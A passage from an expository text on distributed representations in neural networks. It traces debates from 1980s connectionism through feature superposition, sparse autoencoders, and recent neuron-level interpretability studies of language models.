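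Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store beliefs separately in some way that nobody had noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to show that this was likely. Something close to it is possible in their own example. Two of the 16 input units are active only for eggs, so the eight weights leading from them have no effect on the original 16 statements. Adjusting only those weights could add "fish have eggs" to Network A without changing its answers to the original 16, though it might then also accept that dogs have eggs. Comparing Networks A and B can't reveal this, because separately trained networks usually differ throughout, even if they have learned the same statements.

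### What analysts found inside trained networks

Ramsey and colleagues' network had hidden units with no obvious meaning, but some other trained networks were easier to interpret. In his 1986 paper, Hinton trained one on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the network had to switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts. Only six hidden units received the person directly, so those six had to represent all 24 people. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees. It got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three of them right in another.

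None of the six units stood for a person. One mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart. Another unit represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third represented the branch of the family.

Hinton was surprised at first that none of the six units encoding the person represented sex. But every relationship in the data determines the sex of the answer. Colin and his sister Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts, and nobody ever asks the network for Colin's brother or Charlotte's sister, so it can use the same pattern for both. Sex was represented in a different group of units, the six that encoded the relationship, where one unit was devoted entirely to predicting the sex of the answer.

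In this case single units did come to represent something, but they represented features rather than individual people. Hinton had made the results easier to read by shrinking every weight slightly after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large. The narrow layer of six units may have helped too.

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, was larger and harder to interpret. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg reported in 1987 that about 20% of its 80 hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had a clear meaning, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities. So for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as C pronounced as K, they averaged the activations of all the hidden units. They then clustered these averages, grouping the most similar patterns, then grouping those groups, and so on.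 The patterns for vowels separated completely from those for consonants. Vowel patterns for the same letter tended to be close together, while consonant patterns grouped more by similarity of sound.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the clusters were largely the same. The clusters can match because clustering depends only on the distances between patterns. If we reverse the order of the units in the code for four animals, for instance, the pattern for bat changes from 1100 to 0011 and the pattern for trout from 0011 to 1100, but the distance between every pair of animals stays the same. Content can therefore keep the same position relative to other content even when different units represent it.

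Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, looked for directions instead of clusters. Elman trained a network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. Its 70 hidden units received each word together with a copy of their own previous activations. The training data were four sets of 10,000 sentences with a vocabulary of 23 items. Elman raised the share of complex sentences from zero to 75% because the network couldn't learn the task if the hard sentences came first. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or verb, or as singular or plural.

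The network learned to predict a plural verb after "boys who Mary chases", even though the nearest noun is singular. It must have stored whether the first noun was singular or plural, but Elman saw no reason to expect that information in a single unit. He thought a code is distributed because the dimensions that matter span multiple units. Principal component analysis can look for such dimensions. It finds the direction along which the activation patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. As we saw earlier, a state can be described equally well by patterns or by units, and this analysis derives the patterns from the data.

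| Principal component | What Elman found along it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural |
| 1 and 3 | Whether a verb requires, allows or excludes an object, and whether a noun is a subject or an object |
| 4 | Whether a word is a noun or a verb |
| 1 and 11 | How deeply one clause is embedded in another |

In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the activations differ along component 2 from the first word until the main verb. The difference then disappears because it is no longer needed. Embedded clauses follow roughly the same path as the main clause, but in a slightly shifted part of the space. The representation degraded after about three levels of embedding.

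Elman came close to describing relocation when he wrote that the new axes give "a somewhat more localized description" of the hidden patterns. The subject's number is located along a direction across many units. The method doesn't label what each direction represents, however. Elman found embedding depth by comparing carefully chosen sentences, and it showed up partly on component 11, which accounts for much less of the variation than the first few. A researcher could easily miss information they hadn't thought to look for.

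### Clark's objections and the replies

The philosopher Andy Clark used the NETtalk clusters against Ramsey and colleagues. He argued that networks with completely different weights have something in common that connectionist theory can describe if they divide up activation space in the same way. That is a good answer to the claim that such networks share nothing, but the three NETtalk networks had learned from the same data, whereas Networks A and B had not. Also, a cluster of patterns for vowels is more like a concept than a belief. A network could have a region for dogs and a region for fur without having a separate state for the belief that dogs have fur.

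Ramsey and colleagues had considered a more direct proposal, that a belief is the point in activation space the network reaches when it receives the statement. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its hidden units have activations of 21%, 75%, 73% and 12%. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, and the network has only one pattern at a time.

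This reply is convincing for stored beliefs but weaker for those a person is using at a given moment, because a single pattern can contain several contents, as Smolensky's tensor products do. Critics also suggested that a stored belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water around. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but objected that the same weights underlie all of them, so Clouseau's belief about the train, for example, could never be active while his belief about the hotel was idle.

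Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, describes how Clark tried to get around this. Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. If you see a car crash and call an ambulance, your belief that there was a crash is a cause because you wouldn't have called without it, whereas your belief that cats have fur is not. We can make this distinction without finding either belief in the network.

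Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train, without thinking about the hotel. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, his belief about the train would then not be a cause, even though it was the one he used.

The example does defeat Clark's test as Stich states it. But we could ask more narrowly what was active while Clouseau was drawing the conclusion. If the network's state at that moment included a component for the train and none for the hotel, we could remove the train component, leave everything else alone and see whether the network still reached the conclusion. We could do this even if all of Clouseau's beliefs shared the same weights. We can't test whether it would work on Network A, because that network evaluates each statement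 separately and never infers one from another.

So Ramsey and colleagues' case is strongest against localization in weights, since their network suggests that a stored belief need not have weights of its own. It may not follow that there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday idea of tables and chairs either, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables. Stich himself came to doubt the inference. In the reply to Clark, he argued that even if much of everyday psychology's account of beliefs is wrong, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist, and he suspected that the question of whether they exist has no definite answer.

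The case for localization in directions was also incomplete, because Elman showed that the subject's grammatical number varies along component 2, but not that the network uses this component to choose the verb. To test that, one could stop the network after "boy who boys chase", shift its activations along component 2 to the value for "boys", and see whether it now predicts "chase" instead of "chases". Removing single units can't replace this test, because each unit contributes to many directions. Researchers now run such tests on language models, often with directions found with sparse autoencoders.

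## Feature superposition compared with the older ideas

Elman's method could never find more than 70 directions in a layer of 70 units, because it kept them all at right angles. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for many more directions than a layer has neurons because of the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a particular person's name in a text. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether training would produce this arrangement. They used networks so small that they knew every feature in advance.

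### Five features in two dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S (the sparsity), and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has one column for each feature, and column W_i is the direction of feature i. The compressed state h is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To recover feature i, the network takes the dot product of h and W_i and adds a bias b_i. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative results with 0, like the cutoff in the example of Smolensky's two descriptions.

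Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of unequal importance, with only two numbers to store them in.

| Sparsity | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
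| 90% | All five features, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the network would never gain by storing a third feature. The loss of a linear version has roughly this form:

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference between features. If all five features are equally important, keeping two and dropping three gives a loss of 3. Arranging all five in a pentagon leaves none out, but the interference gives a loss of 7.5.

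The ReLU reduces interference when only one feature is active at a time. In a pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference, so the total squared interference falls from 7.5 to 0.95. A negative bias can remove the rest, but it distorts weak features. If each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, a fully active feature has an output of 1 and its neighbors have outputs of 0, but a feature with a value of 0.5 has an output of only 0.28.

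The pentagon fails when certain features are active together. If the corners are numbered 1 to 5 in order and features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along direction 2. The network would be in the same state if feature 2 were active alone with a value of 0.62, so no method of reading the state can distinguish the two cases. This matters less as the features become sparser. Among inputs that contain any feature, 39% contain at least two at 80% sparsity, 20% at 90%, and 2% at 99%.

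### How interference falls as features become rarer

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an even smaller case, with two features and one hidden unit. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The unit's activation is the first feature minus the second, so 1 means only the first is present and −1 means only the second is. If both are present, they cancel out and the network outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the expected error is 2p². A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected error of p.

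| Chance that a feature is present (p) | Error if the network drops one feature | Error if both share the unit | Variance of each feature recovered by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 99% |

If features become ten times rarer, the average error from dropping one falls by a factor of ten, but the average error from interference falls by a factor of 100. The ReLU is also essential, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

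When Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model, they found fairly sharp transitions between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, because it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the basic results. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model.

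### Why a sparse sum can be recovered

Normally, m numbers can't determine n unknowns if n is larger than m. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how they can when most of the unknowns are zero. Suppose that at most k features are active. If two different sets of features produced the same state, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. This is impossible if every group of 2k directions is linearly independent, so only one sparse answer fits. Any two directions in the pentagon are independent, so a single active feature is always identifiable. But because three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, features 1 and 3 together could look like feature 2.

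With suitable random directions, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to represent n possible features when k are active at once. If 20 features are active at once, going from 10,000 possible features to a million requires only about 1.7 times as many dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues point out that if every feature has a fixed chance of being active, adding features also increases k, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of features per dimension still depends heavily on sparsity. Between activation rates of 10% and 0.1%, making every feature ten times rarer allows about five to seven times as many features.

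These results assume a procedure that searches for the sparsest answer, whereas the next layer of a network can only take weighted sums and apply a cutoff. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues that one fixed set of weighted sums needs nearly k² dimensions if it has to work for every combination of k active features. Doubling the number of active features would nearly quadruple the dimensions needed. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that this requirement comes from having to cover the worst case. For any given combination, k times the logarithm of the total number of features is enough with high probability. A network that can tolerate occasional errors could therefore use far more features than the worst-case result suggests.

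### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, but a network can have such neurons without it. In the earlier example, both units take part in patterns P and Q, so each responds to two things. But the example has no superposition, because there are only two patterns and they are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron in a code can help represent every input even if the code has no more features than dimensions.

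Shi and colleagues describe another cause of polysemantic neurons, the random starting weights. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training small networks that had enough neurons for every feature. The starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves imply superposition, and adds that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition.

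The inference does work in the other direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that if there are more features than neurons, they can't each have a neuron of their own. But it is hard to show that a real network has more features than neurons. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons in language models that respond both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they examined. Superposition predicts this result, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that features outnumber neurons. No one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model is due to superposition rather than other causes.

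### Composition and superposition

Readers of the 2022 paper often asked how superposition relates to distributed representation. Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, answered in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023). He argues that the older term covers two different strategies. He uses examples Simon Thorpe devised in 1989, in which a layer of binary neurons has to represent four shapes in four colors.

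| Thorpe's name for the code | Neurons | How it represents a green square | Strategy, according to Olah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for green squares | Neither |
| Semi-local | 8 | One neuron for green, one for square | Composition |
| Highly distributed | 4 | One of 16 patterns over all the neurons | Superposition |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | Two neurons for green, two for square | Both |

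Olah thinks the semi-local and highly distributed codes differ in kind, although these codes look like points on a single scale from local to distributed. Composition helps a network generalize, because whatever the network learns about green applies to green objects of every shape. Superposition lets the network represent more items than it has neurons, but a neuron in the next layer can no longer pick out most colors or shapes with a weighted sum.

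The local code is wasteful but the most flexible. It lets a neuron in the next layer respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. The semi-local code doesn't allow this, for the same reason that Hinton and colleagues' letter units couldn't separate WIG and LEG from WEG and LIG.

According to Olah, the two strategies compete for the same patterns. Twenty binary neurons have 2^20 patterns, or about a million. If features can combine freely, each new feature doubles the number of combinations, so there is room for only 20. If only one feature is ever active, there is room for about a million. Between these extremes, the limit depends on how many features can be active together:

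| Features active at once | Most features that 20 binary neurons could distinguish |
|---|---|
| At most 1 | 1,048,575 |
| At most 2 | 1,447 |
| At most 3 | 184 |
| At most 5 | 42 |
| Any number | 20 |

These are upper limits, since they assume that the rest of the network can decode every pattern.

Olah wrote that neuroscientists or connectionists might well have made this distinction before, and asked readers for references. Hinton and colleagues certainly had both ideas in 1986, since they used shared microfeatures to explain generalization and coarse coding to save units. But they presented generalization and the saving in units as benefits of one kind of representation, whereas Olah explained why a network can't have both in full.

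### Coarse coding

Coarse coding is the older idea closest to feature superposition. In both, overlap increases capacity as long as few things are present at once. But Hinton and colleagues' circles overlapped for neighboring positions, which usually call for similar responses, so the overlap also helped the network generalize. The toy model's features are unrelated, and their overlap only does harm. In this respect the toy model is more like the network that linked spellings to arbitrary meanings, where sharing units also worked only if each element of meaning was rare.

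Features in the toy model can have negative dot products, unlike the patterns in the 1986 examples, which consisted of ones and zeros. If two features have opposite directions, the ReLU can remove the interference between them completely, unless both are active. A designer also chose the size of the circles, whereas training determined which of the toy model's features shared dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

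### Superposed storage

Feature superposition is also superposition in van Gelder's sense, since the same two hidden units store all five of the pentagon's features. The modern definition is narrower because it requires more features than dimensions. Patterns P and Q share two units, so they are superposed in van Gelder's sense but not in the modern one. The modern definition also concerns activations, while van Gelder's best fits knowledge stored in weights. Elhage and colleagues mention work by Cheung and colleagues on storing several independent models in one set of weights, which is closer to what van Gelder had in mind.

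Van Gelder allowed for degrees of superposition but gave no way to measure them in a trained network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a measure. It estimates how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and counts the layer as superposed if it has fewer. The estimate comes from the activations of a sparse autoencoder, so its accuracy depends on how well the autoencoder finds the layer's features.

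### The superposition catastrophe

A version of the superposition catastrophe occurs in the pentagon when features 1 and 3 blend into feature 2. Both theories also predict that a network will separate things it often has to represent together. Bowers and colleagues argued that holding several words at once leads networks to develop selective units. In the toy model, features that are often active together get their own dimensions. The main difference is that Bowers and colleagues looked for separate units, while the toy model needs only separate directions.

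But better directions would not help with Rosenblatt's example, in which the network detects every feature correctly and still can't tell which shape is on top. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they don't address this "binding" problem and treat such a scene as a set of features that occur together. So someone with a complete list of a model's active features might still need something like Smolensky's roles to know what the model represents.

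### Smolensky's two descriptions

Like Smolensky, Elhage and colleagues hold that nonlinearity gives a special status to describing a network by its individual units. In their account, an activation function creates a "privileged basis", and they expect features to line up with neurons only in layers that have one. Word vectors have no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect their individual entries to mean anything.

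Interference also has the same formula as the leakage between Smolensky's fillers. Smolensky could correct the leakage exactly, but only when there were no more roles than dimensions. Sparsity and the ReLU let the toy model exceed that limit, though it makes occasional errors. The ReLU is the same kind of cutoff that made Smolensky's conceptual laws inexact.

With two patterns and two units, each description determines the other, but this also changes beyond the limit. If two units represent five features, infinitely many lists of feature values fit the same state, so we need a further assumption to choose one. We had the same problem finding John and Mary in four numbers that could be divided in other ways. The modern answer is to choose the division with the fewest active features. This is usually right if features are rare, but in the pentagon it would always choose feature 2, even when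 features 1 and 3 were the true cause.

### Is a sparse autoencoder a localist code?

A sparse autoencoder puts this preference into practice. It runs the toy model in reverse, expanding a layer's activations h into a much longer list z and then compressing them again:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The entries of z are called latents, and each has its own direction, a column of D. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most latents at zero. The researcher chooses the number of latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, used up to 34 million, of which about 12 million were ever active.

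Ideally, each latent would stand for one concept. The list z would then look like a localist code, although the neurons' code is distributed. We can test this against Page's two main conditions, that each familiar item has a node that responds most strongly to it and that this stronger response is functionally important. Dozens of latents are typically active at once, but Page allowed for that.

The first condition often holds, but not reliably. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S. It detects them well overall but does not activate for "short", because a latent for that word already carries the information about its first letter. This is called absorption, and the penalty on active latents encourages it, since one latent can represent both the word and its first letter. In Page's terms, the dictionary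 has a node for the word "short" but no reliable node for the class of words beginning with S. One newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduced the rate of absorption in such tests from 0.49 to 0.05.

Functional importance is harder to establish because the language model doesn't contain the latents, and its later layers receive h, not z. Researchers can still test a latent's direction by removing the latent's contribution from h. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 points in raw output score, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After the researchers took the first-letter direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent had no effect, so at least this direction affected the model's behavior.

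The autoencoder can therefore be at least approximately localist without making the language model localist. Page's nodes are physical parts that can be active while their neighbors are not, whereas a feature direction shares its neurons with many other directions. Hinton said one can always invent a vocabulary in which a network counts as localist, and training a sparse autoencoder is a search for that kind of vocabulary. The interesting question is whether the network's own computation uses that vocabulary.

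The localist ideal also appears in the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. They describe the toy model's input as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. On this view, a distributed network is a noisy simulation of a larger localist one. Smolensky would have rejected this view, because he thought that concepts such as coffee vary with their context and have no single exact representation to simulate.

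### How many latents should there be?

Plaut and McClelland asked localists when a network should add a unit, and whether each slice of toast needs its own unit. Training a sparse autoencoder raises the same question, because someone has to choose how many latents to use. With more latents, a general one often splits into several specific ones. This doesn't always mean that the larger dictionary has found finer concepts. Shi and colleagues report an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from just two clusters, yet a dictionary with 1,000 random latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two.

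*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about real models, because latents from a dictionary of one size could be broken down into latents from another. So we can't count a model's concepts by counting latents. The researchers who released a large public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models also noted that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

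### How well do the dictionaries work?

The most basic test is how much of the original activations a dictionary can rebuild. According to Shi and colleagues, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this formula to the unexplained share, where d is the number of latents:

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% unexplained with 16,384 latents and 22% with about a million, and it would still leave 19% with an unlimited number. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries tested, so it is not a proven limit.

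Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the directions are correct. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with the same number of latents. When all features were equally frequent, two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A third design recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure isn't inevitable. But nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers can't tell from the reconstruction score alone whether a dictionary has found them.

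They also tested on real language models how much the learned directions matter. In some autoencoders, they froze the directions at random values or kept them close to random, and trained everything else.

| Test | Trained dictionary | Directions random or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a description when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
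| Changing one fact in the model's output without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results undermine the tests more than they undermine sparse autoencoders in general. When Makelov and colleagues used a task whose mechanism they already understood, dictionaries with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. Models trained on chess moves provide another check because the board position is known. Using the best dictionaries, researchers reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85. Dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.01, so the trained model's representations clearly mattered. But simple classifiers trained to detect each property of the board scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had missed some of the information in the model's representations.

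The unexplained part may also matter more or less than its size suggests. In a 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's representations of concepts into a small component, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to name something in a category. When they swapped the small component for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, it did so in 5%. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance could therefore miss most of what drives a particular behavior, or almost none of it.

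### The same debate or a different question?

Researchers have arguably returned to an old debate. Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and cited work on distributed codes in neuroscience. In a later version of the paper, they traced it to Arora and colleagues, who proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts further back, with Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B.

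They tested that definition on a modern image-recognition network. They added the network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the result resembled its activations for a picture of both. It also worked with photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the sum matched the activations for the combined picture better than either part alone did, whereas adding the pixels of the pictures gave no such improvement. This supports Smolensky's idea that representations combine by addition, but it doesn't show that the network has more features than dimensions.

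Researchers were also looking for sparse codes inside dense ones by 2012. Klindt and colleagues describe a study from that year in which Murphy and colleagues converted dense word vectors into sparse ones, then tested whether people could spot an unrelated word mixed in with the words that scored highest on one dimension. People's precision rose from 46% with a standard method to 92% with the sparse vectors.

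Older confusions have also returned. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses grandmother cells as background for sparse autoencoders, but treats sparse coding and grandmother cells as the same theory. They differ because a cell can be silent for nearly everything and still respond to dozens of different things, as the argument over the Jennifer Aniston cell showed.

The argument that the question has changed is based on what people want from networks. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, divide connectionism into classical and modern periods at about 2010, when large networks became practical for many scientists. They say classical connectionists used models to explore the consequences of theories about the mind, and they quote McClelland's view that a good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation. Modern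 connectionists aim to predict what brains and people will do, and some of them treat accurate prediction as understanding.

This division explains why Page and Plaut could disagree so sharply about models that fitted the same data. They were arguing about which principles should explain human reading and memory. Research on superposition doesn't fully belong to either side. It aims at understanding, as classical connectionism did, but it studies networks that engineers trained for prediction and that nobody proposed as theories of the mind. Guest and Martin discuss networks as models of the brain and behavior, and set engineering uses aside.

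Studying the network itself changes which evidence is relevant. A model of reading could fail because people make different mistakes than it does, but a claim about a language model's features only has to be true of that model. Researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, and can change one direction while leaving the rest of the state alone. Neither Bowers nor Plaut and McClelland could do this with a human brain. This access helps most with questions about what a neuron or direction responds to and what effect it has. It helps less with Plaut and McClelland's question of what counts as one thing, because a larger dictionary can always split things more finely.

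## Do single neurons in language models stand for single concepts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on interpreting a language model's own neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation but isn't a natural unit for human understanding. In that study, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of the neurons it examined were interpretable by its most generous measure.

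In 2026, several groups re-examined this question with newer models and different methods and found most neurons interpretable. Critics questioned how far the results generalize and how much of a model they explain.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. It starts out representing the token alone, and each layer adds two things to it:

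new r = old r + a + m

The first addition, a, comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The second, m, comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream to predict the next token.

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, while its residual stream has only 4,096 numbers per token. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combines them using the logistic function σ:

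activation = g × σ(g) × u

If g is 3, the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only −0.3. So g acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, u determines whether the activation is positive or negative. A neuron therefore has two "poles", which may have different meanings.

The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares this to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. In the neuron's case, the context determines when the model adds the vector.

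### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama produce the right form of a verb. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". In harder pairs, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does". They measured how much more likely the model was to produce the correct form than the incorrect one.

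They first estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference. This is roughly the difference between its activations for the two sentences, multiplied by how much the preference changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 for the plural sentence and 0.5 for the singular one, and each unit adds 0.3 to the preference, its contribution is 0.45. The neurons with the largest contributions formed the "circuit". Arora and colleagues then fixed every other neuron at its average activation over the dataset and calculated

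faithfulness = (score with circuit only − baseline) / (score of full model − baseline)

The baseline is the score with every neuron set to its average value. They also calculated the same fraction with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and the other neurons working normally. A perfect circuit gets 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. They found each circuit from 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Circuits of about 200 neurons were close to perfect on both, and circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

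Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favored autoencoders. First, researchers had often treated the entries of m as neurons, although m is the sum of all the neurons' contributions. Circuits made from those entries were about 100 times as large as circuits made from neurons. Smolensky's geometry explains this difference, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately and does not single out the entries of m. Second, the older method of estimating contributions was noisy. The new method, RelP, holds parts of the nonlinear steps constant while calculating contributions, but the final tests use the original model.

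This result does not show that Llama handles grammar with 200 neurons. The neurons outside the circuit, held at their averages, still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The total also includes a neuron twice if it is in the circuit at two tokens. And the test does not measure what the neurons represent, so a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons could score just as well.

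In a second experiment, which depended more on meaning, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. To answer "Austin" for Dallas, for instance, it has to work out that Dallas is in Texas. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for such intermediate steps, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

### The neuron for cats and cars

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), along with a circuit in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They interpreted the circuit as superposition, meaning that the network had stored the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

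Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this interpretation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that no later neuron responds to that combination of dog neurons, so the network isn't storing a car there for later use. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron itself responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

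The argument about the circuit is based on the right test, because a combination that nothing in the network responds to can't represent anything for the network. It rules out the best-known example of superposition in an image model, but it doesn't affect Gurnee and colleagues' evidence from language models, where several polysemantic neurons together identified a compound word.

The V-shape explanation needs more evidence. Almost any two things have some property in common, so a researcher who looks for one after seeing the neuron's responses will probably find one. If the explanation is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on brain cells, using a cell's responses to some faces to predict its responses to new ones.

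Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable. Cammarata blames design problems that made it hard for the deep layers to learn. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, one neuron would cover many kinds of car, whereas larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars, but the smaller networks did not combine unrelated things.

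This is a problem for the idea that a network short of neurons must mix unrelated features, but it is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' toy model. The features in the toy model are independent of each other, so the network has no broader category to merge them into. Photographs of different cars have a lot in common, so merging them does little harm. The last layer of InceptionV1 may also be an especially easy case, because it has 1,024 neurons and the network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so each category can have its own neuron. A language model has to deal with far more people, places and facts than a layer has neurons.

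### Counting a neuron's jobs

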